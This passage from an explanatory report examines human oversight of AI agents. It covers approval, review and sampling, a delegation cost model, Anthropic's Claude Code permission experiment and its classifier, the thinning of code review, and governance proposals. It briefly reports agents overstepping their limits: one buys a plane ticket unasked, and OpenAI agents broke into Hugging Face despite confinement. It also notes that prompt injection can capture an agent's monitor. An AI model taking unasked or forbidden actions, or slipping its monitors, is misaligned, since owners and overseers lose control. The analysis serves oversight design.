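| Approval of every action | Any visible mistake, before it does harm | Mistakes that look reasonable one step at a time, and anything the person approves out of habit | The person must stay available, and the agent waits at every step |
| Approval of risky actions only | Wrong payments, deletions and messages, before they happen | Earlier mistakes that make a risky action look right, and risks that nobody foresaw | A few interruptions, plus the work of deciding what is risky |
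| Review afterwards | Mistakes that show in the finished work | Nothing in particular, but it can come too late | One longer check per task, with no waiting for the agent |
| Sampling | Frequent mistakes and patterns across many cases | Most individual mistakes, and often the rare ones altogether | A fraction of the cost of a full review |

### Before, after or now and then

The best agent in TheAgentCompany's 2024 test took about 29 steps per task. If a person took half a minute to approve each step, they would spend nearly 15 minutes on each task and be interrupted about 29 times.

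Approving only the risky actions takes much less work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by customers' agents running on the company's models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across steps, about 21% of 29-step tasks would contain at least one, so a person could review every irreversible action without looking at the other 79% of tasks. The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude classified the actions and often couldn't tell whether one was real or part of a test.

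Approval also works only if the person can see what is wrong. The traveller whose agent booked Lisbon for the wrong week might have noticed the mistake if asked to approve "flights and hotel, 13 to 16 May, £570", but probably not if asked to approve "payment, £570". *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) calls giving the user enough context a key challenge. In its example, an agent sent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late for a refund.

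In November 2024 Deloitte favoured keeping a human on the loop to review an agent's decisions after they were made, which it thought could make agents "more suitable for deployment today". It compared such an agent to a junior employee who does useful work while learning on the job and asks an expert when stuck. This made sense for much of the work companies were trying, since little is lost if a reviewer finds a badly drafted report the next morning. The comparison is a little generous, though, because an agent retains a correction only if the scaffold saves it.

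Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards can only improve the agent's next attempt. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommended that actions a person reviews only afterwards be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Some actions are reversible only for a while. A shop can correct a wrong price more easily within a minute than after a hundred customers have paid it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices.

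Sampling mostly helps people estimate how often an agent fails. If a company checks 50 randomly chosen tasks and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 6%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.5%, it would need about 600 tasks without a mistake. Both figures assume that the checker notices every error.

A sample can also reveal problems that no single decision shows. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens CVs, interviews candidates and makes the final choice. A manager could approve each appointment in good faith without seeing that the agent favours one group. The bias might become clear only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

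### When does checking pay?

A simple cost model shows when it makes sense to delegate a task. A person can do the task for a cost of *H*, and the agent costs *A* to run and succeeds with probability *p*. Before the result takes effect, a person reviews it at a cost of *R* and catches a share *d* of the agent's errors. If they catch an error, they do the task themselves for *H*. If they miss it, it causes a loss of *L*. Reviewed delegation pays if

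A + R + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L] < H

and delegation without review pays if

A + (1 − p)L < H

Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is £60, *A* is £6 and *R* is £15. If the review catches every error, delegation breaks even when *p* equals (A + R) ÷ H, or 35%. An agent that fails most of the time can therefore be worth using if reviewing its work costs little. With the same *H* and *A*, an agent that completes 24% of its tasks, as the best one in TheAgentCompany's 2024 test did, would be worth using only if a review cost less than about £8. If a review cost £54 or more, even an agent that never failed would save nothing.

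Without review, the result depends mainly on *L*. The table shows the average cost per task for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time.

| | A missed error costs £500 | A missed error costs £2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | £60 | £60 |
| Agent, no review | £31 | £106 |
| Agent, review catches every error | £24 | £24 |
| Agent, review catches half the errors | £35 | £73 |
| Agent, review catches 13.6% of errors | £43 | £108 |

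Perfect review is the cheapest option in both columns. But when a missed error costs £2,000, review must catch at least 63% of errors for delegation to save money. A review that catches 13.6% is slightly more expensive than no review, because it costs £15 and prevents only about £13 of losses.

In this model, checking a random sample isn't a good way to prevent losses. The average cost changes linearly with the share of tasks checked, so checking everything or checking nothing is always at least as cheap as checking some. Sampling is worth its cost only if the company learns enough about *p* from it or focuses it on tasks where errors are more likely or more expensive.

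Several things could change these results. A reviewer who spots a wrong date can often correct it in a minute instead of redoing the task. But a caught error can also take longer than *H* to deal with, as when Devin's failed attempts at one feature took up hours of an Answer.AI employee's time. Errors may also happen at the same time. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender with a loan-approval chatbot that fails 1% of the time and just enough staff to handle those failures. A shared fault that stopped every copy of the chatbot at once would also stop lending.

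### How many errors do people catch?

*d* is the least certain number in the model. People tend to trust automated systems more than they should, which researchers call automation bias, and they pay less attention when they have to approve many requests in a row. Shavit and colleagues worried in 2023 that approval could become a "rubber stamp".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for permission before certain actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

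Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate program that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped only six commands that the classifier had let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also published these results to justify a change to its product. From 14 August 2026, Claude Code would use the classifier by default on most individual and team subscriptions, instead of asking the user to approve each action. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in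 a session, the user has to approve actions again.

The 13.6% figure also doesn't apply directly to the cost model, because approving a command takes seconds, whereas the £15 in the example might buy a quarter of an hour of someone's attention. The last row of the table shows the result if people do that longer review as carelessly as they click "approve".

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, but most requests are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but people still seem to engage more with one decision about the whole task than with a long series of small ones. This suggests asking them fewer, larger questions.

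### How often do people let agents run?

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. In August the company reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands.

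Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is what a human on the loop is supposed to do, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. About a third of interruptions (32%) were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users already had enough help to continue alone.

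Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls by all its customers' agents had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People were less involved in the complex tasks, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Anthropic suggested that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may both set harder tasks and give agents more freedom.

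Claude Code also stops to ask the user questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Answering takes the user little effort, but the questions help only if the agent can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and agents have improved unevenly at this.

### What happened to code review

Software companies provide larger-scale evidence because they record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written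 by AI.

AI may not account for all of this increase, because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. After adjusting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues put the increase at 1.46 times. The added pull requests were larger on average, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, and review became thinner:

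| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. Pull requests with AI-written code got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same person in the same month, so reviewers weren't singling out AI-written code for less attention.

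Despite this, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the defects that people no longer did, or people had never caught many serious ones. The damage may also not have shown yet, since a lenient reviewer merges more and nobody undoes a change until they notice a fault in it. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, but it's unclear from the data whether they repaired old code or new AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

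In the cost model's terms, the company used less human attention on each change without knowing what happened to *d*. By April 2026 it was also spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted pull requests, or about $19 per pull request. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so other companies may gain less.

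Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

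*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for work by people alone. This may be because those contributors used AI for easier tasks, a possibility the study leaves for future research.

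Reviewers have also begun to use AI. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. When an AI tool had commented on a pull request, 89% checked whether its comments were valid. Using AI can make review much less work, but people who check only what it flags will tend to miss any other problems.

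### Proposals for better oversight

Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices for the companies that build and run agents and for the people who use them:

1. Test the agent on the kind of task it will do.
2. Limit its actions, and require approval for those with high stakes.
3. Give it cautious defaults, such as assuming that users don't want to spend money.
4. Show users what it did and why.
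5. Have a second AI system monitor it.
6. Make its actions traceable to a person or company.
7. Make sure that someone can always switch it off.

Most of these practices are harder to carry out than they sound. Monitoring every output with a second copy of the same model can double the running cost, while a smaller model may miss more, and a prompt injection that takes over the agent might take over its monitor too. Switching an agent off can leave work half done. If it has sent two of five invitations to a meeting, someone has to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. The researchers therefore suggested that agents prepare for an interruption before they start. They also said that the seven practices wouldn't be enough, and they left open how to measure whether human oversight works. Anthropic's experiment is one of the few attempts to measure this.

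Chan and colleagues focused more on what outsiders can see, and examined three measures. An identifier would tell an airline, for example, that it is dealing with an agent and which one. Real-time monitoring would analyse an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs would keep a record for someone to review later. The company running an agent can usually see everything it does, but the airline sees only the requests that reach its own website. How much can be seen also depends on whether people run agents through a large provider or on their own machines. The researchers didn't call for immediate adoption, because the same records could threaten users' privacy and give a few companies more power. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can record their own activity in more detail than people do, but that they act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring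 to work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust its output too much (automation bias), disregard that output and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require them to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. An agent that books holidays probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

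These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as they give up more control to an agent. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, but accept that the balance of risk and benefit also depends on the task and on what the people actually do.

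The best reply is probably that keeping a person in control doesn't always reduce the risk. Anthropic doesn't discuss the paper, but in its experiment, human approval blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a classifier would have blocked 89%. If people approve nearly everything, taking the decision away from them may make an agent safer.

However, the classifier is a constraint that someone defined in advance, and the user can still stop the agent, so Claude Code with the classifier would still be semi-autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition. The reply is an effective argument against requiring a person to approve every action, but it doesn't refute their main claim that an agent needs limits it can't remove. Good intent doesn't guarantee such limits either, since OpenAI had meant to confine the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

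A second reply is that full autonomy may be harmless when little is at stake. In the cost model, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time is worth using without review if each error costs £500. But the model includes only the losses that the agent's owner pays. If each error costs £2,000 and a stranger bears £1,500 of that, the owner still pays an average of £31 per task and has no reason to do the work for £60 instead, even though the full average cost is £106.
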